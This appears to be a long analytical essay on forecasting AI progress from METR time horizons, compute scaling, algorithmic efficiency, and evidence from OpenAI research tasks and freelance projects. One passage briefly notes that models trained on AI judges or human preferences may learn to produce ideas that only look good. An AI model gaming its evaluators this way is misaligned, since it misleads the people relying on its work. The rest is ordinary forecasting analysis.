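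Nguyen and Fithian's ability scale doesn't fully answer Gregory Lewis's objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, because the scale's units come from success rates on METR's particular tasks. If such results can only rank models, they can't show whether progress is speeding up.

### Running out of hard tasks

Ho and colleagues point out that an ordinary benchmark can compare models only when their scores fall in the middle of its range. A time horizon has the same problem when an agent can solve most of the longest tasks, because there are too few harder tasks to show where its success rate falls below 50%.

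The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original task set ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even on the larger set, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval was 66 hours. That is more than twice as long as any task METR had, so it comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the data. Cotra notes that METR also has fewer very long tasks, and that the estimates of how long humans take to complete them are more often guesses.

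In November, six months after METR warned about values above 16 hours, Kinniment and colleagues introduced longer tasks. These should have fixed the most obvious part of this problem, because the longest tasks now cover a horizon of around a working week. The paper's title nevertheless describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

One reason is that timing humans takes many hours of skilled work. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. For 20 tasks that each take a working week, they would need 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original study took combined. According to Newsroom America, the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

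If these estimates are about as accurate as METR's earlier ones, many will be wrong by a factor of two or more. Averaging over several tasks reduces the effect of independent errors, but it can't correct a shared tendency to underestimate long projects. If the estimators all guessed one week for work that takes two, AI would have reached a two-week horizon one doubling earlier than the chart suggests.

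### Horizons for other kinds of work

METR found exponential growth in other fields too, but the time horizons differ greatly between fields. Growth rates can vary even within software, as results on SWE-Bench Verified showed. A forecast for one kind of work therefore needs its own starting horizon and perhaps its own doubling time.

Agreement between fields may support METR's trend less strongly than the number of fields suggests. A critic writing at Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that the other benchmarks share many of METR's problems: annotators often guessed how long tasks take humans instead of measuring it, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of the benchmarks. Shared errors would not by themselves show that the trend is false.

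In some fields, the time a task takes a human may not be a useful measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier METR work that found human time was a poor predictor of AI success in understanding videos, plausibly because a person may need an hour to watch a video before answering a simple question about it. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

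When task length only weakly predicts an agent's success, the agent's time horizon is very unstable. With METR's standard curve, the 50% horizon in minutes is 2^(α/β), where β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, so a small β magnifies any change in α. Suppose α rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which adds about two percentage points to the agent's success rate. The horizon grows by 12% if β is 0.6, but doubles from 32 to 64 minutes if β is 0.1. In a field where β is small, a rapidly growing horizon could reflect a very small improvement, and the success rate would be a better measure of progress.

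### Comparing AI with people who also fail

METR doesn't use failed human attempts to set the length of a task or to decide what success rate an AI needs. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised AI horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that many people can't finish is harder than it appears from the times of those who succeeded.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes this argument further, claiming that requiring the same success rate at every task length makes AI progress towards human performance look slower than it is. People also become less reliable as tasks get longer, so an AI could match them at every length and still have a finite 50% horizon. Its alternative is to find the task length at which the AI's success rate falls below the human rate.

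In an invented example, one AI is no better than another at one-hour tasks, but its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

| | People | First AI | Second AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success on a one-hour task | 82% | 89% | 89% |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 48% | 43% | 57% |
| 50% time horizon | 13 hours | 11 hours | 25 hours |
| Length at which the AI falls to the human success rate | – | 8 hours | 4,096 hours |

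The 50% horizon slightly more than doubles, while the human-relative horizon grows 512-fold. If the second AI's success rate fell as slowly with task length as the human rate does, the AI would outperform people at every length and its human-relative horizon would be infinite. The method can therefore produce figures as strange as 444 billion minutes.

Comparing AIs with people is a good idea, but the resulting horizon is a poor quantity to extrapolate. On 4,096-hour tasks, both the people and the second AI in the example succeed only about 4% of the time, so matching people on them would have little practical value. The horizon also depends heavily on who the people are. METR's participants did not know the projects beforehand and were told to finish quickly. Professionals who know a project and can work until they finish would probably fail less often on long tasks.

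The post acknowledges that the horizons are sensitive to the human baseline and that METR needs better baselines. A stronger baseline moved the estimated date when AI reaches human level on these software tasks from early to late 2026. METR could test that estimate by having experienced professionals attempt the new long tasks under the same conditions as the AI agents, and counting their failures as well as their successes.

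## Can measured capability be tied back to compute?

A doubling time describes how fast AI has improved without explaining why. A line fitted to dates cannot anticipate the two changes in the trend that are central to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of how AI could automate its own research. Growth in compute could slow as developers run into limits on chips, investment and energy, and AI could speed up AI research, which would make the trend steeper.

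Growth in compute will probably slow at some point because larger investments take longer to carry out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can rent up to $30 million of chips almost immediately, but needs one to two years to build a $3 billion data centre. Expansion that depends on a new $300 billion chip factory would take four to five years.

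Forecasters can allow for such changes by going back to compute as the input and trying to predict capability from it, without using loss as a step in between.

### Fitting scores to compute

Owen's 2024 study for Epoch AI, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of public models on BIG-Bench. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen could predict the overall score from compute but not the scores on individual tasks. Owen also combined models from different developers, although some developers get much more capability per FLOP than others.

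In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to correct for these differences. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families, each made up of models of different sizes with similar training. A single number per model captured nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three numbers captured about 97%. Within each family, the first number rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9), but the line differed from family to family.

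This allowed them to express any model's ability as the compute that Meta's Llama 2 family would have needed to match it. In a made-up example, a Llama 2 model trained with 10^23 FLOP has an ability of 5, and ability rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in compute. A model from another family with an ability of 5.5 then counts as 10^23.5, or about 3 × 10^23, Llama-2-equivalent FLOP, however much compute its developer used.

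Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves on 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. On tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly, such as unscrambling words, their measures predicted scores much better than raw compute did. They also predicted GPT-4's results on two agent benchmarks from weaker models. They published their formulas in May 2024, and that September the predictions held up well on 20 newer models.

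This is good evidence that easier benchmarks can predict harder ones. It is less useful for a timeline, because a forecaster can apply the method to a new model only after getting its benchmark scores. To start from compute alone, the forecaster has to guess how efficient a future model family will be. Pimpale and colleagues point out that using an existing family's efficiency ignores better algorithms and so underestimates future scores.

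Krajewski and colleagues avoided the problem by training all the models themselves. In 130 runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, they found that a simple formula described accuracy on 12 benchmarks:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0, and C is training compute. A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. If Q is 50% at 10^21 FLOP and α is 0.2, the formula predicts 65% at 10^22 and 76% at 10^23. Unlike the scaling law for loss, the formula has no floor to estimate, because it assumes the highest possible accuracy is 100%.

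They compared this formula with the two-step method, with the loss on correct answers as its intermediate step. They fitted all the curves on runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested them on larger ones.

| Method | Average relative error |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy directly from compute | 2.0% |
| Through loss, with an S-shaped second step | 6.4% |
| Through loss, with a straight-line second step | 6.7% |

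The loss measures that Krajewski and colleagues tried all tracked accuracy closely, with an R² above 0.95, so the second step, predicting accuracy from loss, looked sound. They think the two-step method did worse because small errors in predicted loss became larger errors in predicted accuracy.

The result favours predicting capability directly from compute, without using loss, when a developer scales up a fixed recipe. It is much weaker evidence about timelines, because the largest test run used only 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The fit also excluded results less than five percentage points above guessing, so the formula cannot predict when models will begin to solve tasks that none can solve yet. In a separate test, the average error was 4.7% across all 12 benchmarks, but more than 13% on one of the programming benchmarks. Models trained on C4's general web text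 instead performed at chance on maths and coding.

Pimpale and colleagues' backtest covers models from many developers, so it is closer to what an outside forecaster has to do. Compute and release date predicted leading models' scores about equally well. But when the researchers used all the models and tested only the curve from each measure to the benchmark score, the typical error was 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date. This is probably because developers release small and large models at the same time, so the release date is a poor guide to an ordinary model's capability. Among leading models, later releases nearly always used more compute. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest is weak evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

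For their own forecast, they used release date to predict Elo and Elo to predict benchmark score. They predicted that by January 2026 agents would solve 54% of SWE-Bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best scaffolds. They warned that these figures might be too low because the method left out the growing use of compute while answering.

That warning applies to the older studies too, since they relate capability mainly to pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. Krajewski and colleagues (2025) also leave out these gains, because they tested their models before any post-training.

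### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied the idea to METR's measure. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. New ideas become harder to find, so algorithmic efficiency can keep growing at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing.

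The time horizon and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at roughly constant rates for years. Whitfill and colleagues concluded that the two rates are proportional:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

On a logarithmic scale, doubling every year is half as fast as quadrupling every year. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, the horizon's doubling time would rise from seven months to 14.

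One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that forecast, the slowdown delays a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability by seven years. More distant targets are delayed more because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown.

These delays depend on the seven-month doubling time, and more recent growth has been faster. In the earlier extrapolation with a four-month doubling time, AI reaches a one-month horizon in May 2027 and a horizon of one working year in July 2028. If compute growth halves at the start of 2028, the first date stays the same and the second moves to about February 2029, a delay of seven months. This calculation assumes the faster trend would otherwise continue. If that trend came from a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning, progress could slow even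 without a change in total compute.

Whitfill and colleagues checked their model on two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models differ in size but had similar training. Horizon rose roughly in a straight line with compute on logarithmic scales, and one slope for both families explained about 91% of the variation within them. The Qwen horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, and the Llama measurements were less careful than METR's usual ones.

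The line also flattened somewhat for the largest models. Allowing for this small bend lengthened the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Including the number of human researchers mattered much less, since halving compute growth still reduced horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

Their most debatable assumption is that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a rapid acceleration in which AI researchers improve algorithms without more computing power. The model can therefore estimate the effect of a slowdown, but it cannot show whether AI research would make up for it.

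### From effective compute to time horizon in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model allows for both possibilities. It uses the METR trend to decide how much effective compute a milestone requires, then simulates when developers will have that much:

1. It estimates how effective compute has grown with human researchers alone. This turns the trend of horizon against release date into a trend of horizon against effective compute.
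2. It extends the new trend to the time horizon chosen for the Automated Coder, the milestone at which AI can take over a leading company's coding, and reads off the effective compute required.
3. It simulates future growth in compute, the research workforce and AI's contribution to research, which together determine how quickly algorithms improve.
4. It places the milestone at the date when simulated effective compute reaches the requirement.

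Suppose that effective compute has grown tenfold a year while the horizon has doubled every four months. Each doubling then takes 2.15 times as much effective compute, and a target seven doublings away takes about 215 times as much. At the old growth rate, developers would reach the target in 2.3 years. They would need 3.9 years if a compute slowdown reduced growth to fourfold a year, or 1.6 years if AI research raised it to thirtyfold.

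The AI Futures Project also expects later doublings to need less additional effective compute than earlier ones. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite. If each doubling in the example takes 10% less time than the one before, and effective compute still grows tenfold a year, the seven doublings take 1.7 years and the horizon becomes infinite after 3.3 years.

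Past data give little guidance on this choice. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about it and that different choices can lead to vastly different predictions. They have since added two other ways to set the required effective compute, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers.

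### Compute, algorithms and time have risen together

Any forecast of a slowdown needs to know how much of past progress came from compute. The simple version of these models is:

horizon growth = γ × (compute growth + algorithmic growth)

Here γ is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and growth is again logarithmic. Suppose the horizon grows tenfold a year and training compute fourfold. That fits perfectly with a γ of 1 and algorithms becoming 2.5 times as efficient each year, but also with a γ of 0.5 and algorithms becoming 25 times as efficient. If training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the horizon would grow 2.5-fold a year in the first case and fivefold in the second.

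To separate these explanations, researchers need models that differ in compute but share the same algorithms. More data from leading models won't help as long as compute keeps growing while algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four sizes in each, and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The estimate was fourfold using only the Llama 2 models and twentyfold using only the Llama 3.1 models, and the full uncertainty range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold.

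In their central estimate, the capability index would still rise by 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) if training compute stayed constant, compared with the actual 0.55. Under their conversion to time horizons, the horizon would double every 7.5 months (range 4.5 to 22). In Whitfill and colleagues' model, holding all research compute constant would make horizon growth fade towards zero, because algorithmic progress also depends on growing experiments. The two calculations hold different things constant, but a forecaster who expects a slowdown has to choose between them.

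Algorithmic progress may also depend on compute because some improvements save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two such changes could account for most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023: replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, and later adopting Chinchilla's balance between model size and data. Measured algorithmic efficiency can therefore rise simply because training runs get bigger.

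*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had found this effect negligible. The newer estimate relies on extrapolation and is sensitive to how well LSTMs scale, so its exact figures are uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless considers it conclusive that multiplying compute by a single efficiency factor is wrong. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only once developers have enough compute to use them. In that case, a compute slowdown would also delay algorithmic gains, and automated researchers could not compensate with better algorithms alone.

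### How loss comes back in

Researchers can count FLOP, but effective compute also depends on how much better one algorithm is than another, and comparing algorithms requires a measure of performance, often loss. Pimpale and colleagues, Owen, and the Whitfill team all adjusted training compute for the loss that the Chinchilla formula predicts.

Whitfill and colleagues used the adjustment to correct for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. It raised the share of variation explained by a single slope from 91% to 95% and removed some of the flattening among the largest models. The table shows how much adjusted compute depends on the loss formula. It compares results under the original Chinchilla values and under Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit for three models similar to Llama 3.1, all trained on 15 trillion tokens.

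| Parameters | Training FLOP | Adjusted, original values | Adjusted, corrected values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 405 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |

The largest model has 88 times the adjusted compute of the smallest with the original values, and about 260 times with the corrected ones. The corrected values spread the same improvement in time horizon over a wider range of compute, which makes γ about a fifth smaller. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at 0.454 and algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. If time horizon doubles every seven months and compute grows fourfold a year, a γ one-fifth smaller would imply algorithmic progress of about 6.5-fold a year. Their forecast of the delay would hardly change, since it uses only the ratio of past growth rates,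 but a forecast that needs the separate contribution of algorithms would change a lot.

The time horizon may also have a deeper connection to prediction error. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a task as a series of independent steps that must all succeed. If the chance of error at each step is ε, the longest task an agent completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. An error rate of 1% gives 69 steps, and 0.5% gives 138. If the error rate falls as a power of compute, much as reducible loss does, the horizon grows as a power of compute.

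This explains the general shape of the trend, but the model is too simple. It implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found that it was between a quarter and a sixth. The model also leaves out real agents' ability to notice and correct mistakes. The error rate per task step is not the same as the error in predicting a token, so the argument gives no way to calculate a time horizon from pretraining loss.

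A forecaster can avoid using loss by defining effective compute through benchmarks, as Ruan and colleagues did with Llama 2 equivalents. But then capability rises with effective compute partly by definition. The forecast still depends on separate estimates of how quickly compute and algorithms will improve, and those estimates have to use the same measure of performance.

Mixing the measures can make a forecast exaggerate the delay from a slowdown in effective compute. Suppose the horizon and a loss-based estimate of effective compute both grow tenfold a year, but half of the horizon's logarithmic growth comes from better post-training, which the loss-based estimate misses. If the logarithmic growth of effective compute halves, the horizon's predicted growth falls to 3.2-fold a year. If post-training keeps improving at its old rate, the horizon will actually grow 5.6-fold a year.

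## Do high scores and long time horizons carry over to real work?

A forecaster could predict the time horizon correctly and still be wrong about AI's effects, because METR's tasks have clearer instructions and are easier to score automatically than most paid work. They also leave out the context that people bring to a job, such as earlier conversations and familiarity with the project. METR says its two-hour tasks would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

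Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few issues from METR's own code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At those rates, a job that takes an outsider eight hours would take an insider between about half an hour and an hour and a half.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites five differences between METR's tasks and real work that METR's own researchers had listed. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, put few limits on resources, rarely penalize a single mistake, and take place in an environment that changes only when the agent acts. When a programmer releases a new version of a program, by contrast, a colleague may change the code halfway through, and one wrong command can delete customers' data.

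Results also depend on which tasks are tested. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it leaves out work that AI is unlikely to manage soon, so benchmark scores may rise faster than performance on work overall. METR found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly.

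### Messier tasks and human judges

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals or a changing environment, and gave one point for each. Each extra point lowered success rates by roughly 8%, after allowing for task length. Success rates rose about as quickly on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which suggests that AI systems will reach a given success rate later on messy work but improve at a similar pace. But the average task scored only 3.2 and none scored above 8, and they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

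Automatic scoring can also miss problems that a person would notice. In a 2025 follow-up, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. Its code passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but reviewers found that none of it was ready to add to the projects. Common problems were missing tests, poor formatting and code that would be hard to maintain. A person would have needed just under half an hour on average to fix a solution that had passed the tests, so the code was still useful as a draft.

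In a larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three projects reviewed AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-Bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests, even after the researchers adjusted for the fact that maintainers sometimes reject good human work. The share they would accept also seemed to grow more slowly than the benchmark score, though the researchers considered that result only suggestive.

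Much stronger models have the same problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents complete the tasks that their own researchers give them. The best figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the second of two reports with that title, published in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in:

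| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI described its approach in the first report, in September. An AI agent classified each session as a success or a failure, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Such sessions are probably more common in open-ended work, so the remaining tasks may be better defined than the work as a whole. The September figures also counted successes that needed human help. A researcher intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

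The tasks that researchers delegated changed between March and October, which could explain part of the improvement. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and the share of training-run checks rose from 10% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any agent getting better.

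The table could instead understate the improvement if researchers chose harder tasks within each time range as they came to trust the agents. OpenAI did find that they delegated longer and higher-level tasks over time. Repeating a fixed set of tasks with each new model would separate improvement in the agents from changes in how researchers delegate.

Researchers seem to find the agents useful despite the failures. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of agent computation a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. An agent that fails half the time can be worth using if its failures do little harm and are easy to spot, so the success rate doesn't directly measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds people up.

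### Naam's argument and the replies to it

Naam compared data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models at 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

The index implied a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1, 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must have been about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are more useful for judging whether benchmark results carry over to work, because they compare each model with itself, while these larger ratios compare the companies' agents with the best model at the time.

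A bend in the line between the index and the time horizon is a more plausible explanation for the factor of 33 than a flaw in the index as a measure. The conversion to hours is imprecise, but under Ho and colleagues' formula the index would have to be off by 0.95, almost the whole difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, to produce that factor.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, because METR's curve treats tasks of the same length as equally hard when their difficulty varies. If the true horizons are a tenth as long, Naam's gap shrinks from 33 to about 3.

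Another reply is that Anthropic may be so far ahead of OpenAI and Google that data from those two companies would not represent the frontier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it has not published success rates like OpenAI's. But a 33-fold lead is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Anthropic is unlikely to be that far ahead, given that one of the top two models on Epoch AI's index is OpenAI's.

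The third reply is that some of the delegated tasks were impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to implement an idea that can't work. METR's set contains few such tasks, because people have completed most of the tasks in it.

Impossible tasks affect 80% horizons much more than 50% horizons. Suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible at every length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones:

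0.80 / 0.85 = 0.94

With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier invented example, this shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of about five, but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.5. If 20% or more of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon.

Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of Naam's gap, but nobody knows how common they are. OpenAI could estimate this by asking experienced researchers to attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed.

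Naam's method is probably not the only cause of the gap. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set.

### Work that depends on judgement

Models are harder to train for work that no computer can check, which is the basis of a common argument for longer timelines described in *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*. For example, feedback on research taste, the ability to choose promising questions, is very slow because even peer reviewers often can't tell how important an idea will be. Developers who use AI judges or human preferences in place of this feedback may train models to produce ideas that only look good.

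Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this kind in their November 2026 measurements. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models still improved at evaluation design, where METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier were clearly below it. These ratings rank the models but don't measure how far apart they are, so a forecaster cannot calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

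This is a serious gap in the evidence for timeline forecasts, because choosing what to study is one of the tasks AI would have to take over before it could automate research. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. This may be because agents plan badly, or because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

### Freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) created the *Remote Labor Index* to test agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good.

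The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%.

A forecaster who predicted in 2025 that benchmark progress would not carry over to messy commercial work would have been badly wrong about these projects. The work is much more varied than METR's tasks, and no program grades it. It is still easier to delegate than most jobs, because each project comes with a written brief and the necessary files, and the freelancer didn't need years of experience with the client.

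### Does a better model make professionals faster?

Experiments with human workers can connect training compute to economic value without using loss or benchmark scores. In Merali (2024), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 300 professional translators did 1,800 tasks with help from one of 13 language models trained with different amounts of compute. For every tenfold increase in compute, translators finished 12.3% faster, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and their earnings per minute, including bonuses for quality, rose by 16.1%. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators.

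A second experiment by Merali (2025) involved more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in AI models reduced the time they needed to complete tasks by about 8%. Merali attributed 56% of the gain to compute and the rest to better algorithms. The gains were larger for analysis than for tasks in which the AI had to use tools over several steps.

The 8% saving can't be compared directly with the several-fold yearly growth in time horizons because the two figures measure different things. A professional using AI as an assistant still needs time to read its answers and decide what to do with them, however good the model is. A model that can complete the whole task removes most of that time, so the saving may grow suddenly when people begin to delegate. Merali's trend would not show this change if nearly all the data came from people using AI as an assistant.

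METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found a much larger effect. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task had a clear numerical goal, which suits current models well, so the result probably doesn't apply to work like evaluation design. Merali's tasks differed from this one in many ways, so comparing the two results can't show how much of the difference comes from the models.

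### A constant gap or a growing one?

If real-world horizons are always shorter than METR's by the same factor, a forecaster can correct for it:

delay = doubling time × log2(gap)

If time horizons double every four months, a constant 33-fold gap delays every date by 20 months, and a 133-fold gap by 28 months. A growing gap is much worse for a forecast because real-world horizons then double more slowly, and the delay increases with each doubling.

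The OpenAI and freelance data allow a rough check. The OpenAI estimate comes from drawing METR's type of curve through the two success rates, placed at three and six hours, the approximate middles of the two time ranges (more exactly 2.8 and 5.7, since the scale is logarithmic). The freelance estimate uses the projects' median length of 11.5 hours and a slope of 0.6. The table compares the resulting 50% horizons with the longest METR horizon from about the same time.

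| Work | Date | Implied 50% horizon | METR's tasks | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freelance projects | October 2025 | 10 minutes | 2 h 17 min (GPT-5) | 14 |
| Freelance projects | November 2026 | 2.5 hours | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) | 16 |
| OpenAI research | March 2026 | 51 minutes | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 14 |
| OpenAI research | October 2026 | 2 h 13 min | about 40 hours (GPT-6 Astra) | 18 |

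The gaps are similar, and both fall within the 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers. Prior context might therefore explain much of the gap at OpenAI, if the estimated human times there assume a researcher who knows the project. It is a less plausible explanation for the gap in freelance work, because the professionals were outsiders too. Weak visual skills and stricter human judges probably matter more in that case.

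These figures are too rough to show that the gap is constant. With a slope of 0.5 for the freelance projects, the gap would shrink from 32 to 22, and with a slope of 0.7 it would grow from 7 to 13. The OpenAI rows use a Claude model for March. If OpenAI's own models were less capable than that model, the gap at OpenAI started smaller and has grown more than the table suggests. The implied horizon at OpenAI doubled about every five months, slightly slower than METR's recent trend. It was 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026 and would reach a working month of 167 hours in May 2029 at that rate, or in November 2028 if it doubled every four months.

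Naam's evidence for a growing gap is that OpenAI's time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The curve through the two success rates in the OpenAI table also shows slow growth, with the 80% horizon rising from 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October, a doubling time of about 19 months. At that pace, agents would not complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability until about 2041.

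But this calculation is very sensitive to small changes in the data, because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. If agents had succeeded on 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and its 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. The doubling time would fall to about six months, and the date would move from 2041 to early 2031. OpenAI's data on shorter tasks are a better basis for Naam's estimate, though four months is a short time to measure a trend, and changes in delegation can affect short tasks too.

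A slow rise at 80% could also come from impossible tasks, if they are more common among longer jobs. If 5% of ten-minute tasks and 20% of one-hour tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon could never pass an hour, and the gap would keep growing however capable the agents became. People would have the same limit, so the growing gap would be little help in predicting when agents will match them. Comparing agents' success rates with people's on the same tasks would be more useful.

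## What level of each variable would count as transformative?

Barnett and Besiroglu took their threshold for k-performance from the length of a scientific paper. Forecasters who use the time horizon must similarly choose the length of task an AI has to complete before it can take over a job, but nobody has measured a time horizon for any human profession that they could use as a target.

The AI Futures Project sets its main threshold at the Automated Coder, a step towards transformative AI. In its model, an Automated Coder speeds up AI research until a company has Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That later milestone is much closer to the usual definitions of transformative AI, but the time-horizon threshold applies only to the Automated Coder.

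### The time horizon of an Automated Coder

The project chose the time horizon because it is easier to measure than the alternatives. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that METR's trend has flaws but still considered it the best single piece of evidence for predicting when AI will automate coding.

In that update, published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. He did so because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not because of a calculation. The cut may also count the same evidence twice, since Opus 4.6's long time horizon had already made the trend look faster. It is justified only if the model was more useful than its time horizon suggested.

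Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months. The table shows how each change affects a simple extrapolation. It starts in February 2026 from an 80% horizon of 1.1 hours, roughly that of Opus 4.6, with a working year taken as 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | One working year | Three working years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5 months | January 2031 | October 2031 |
| 4 months | September 2029 | March 2030 |

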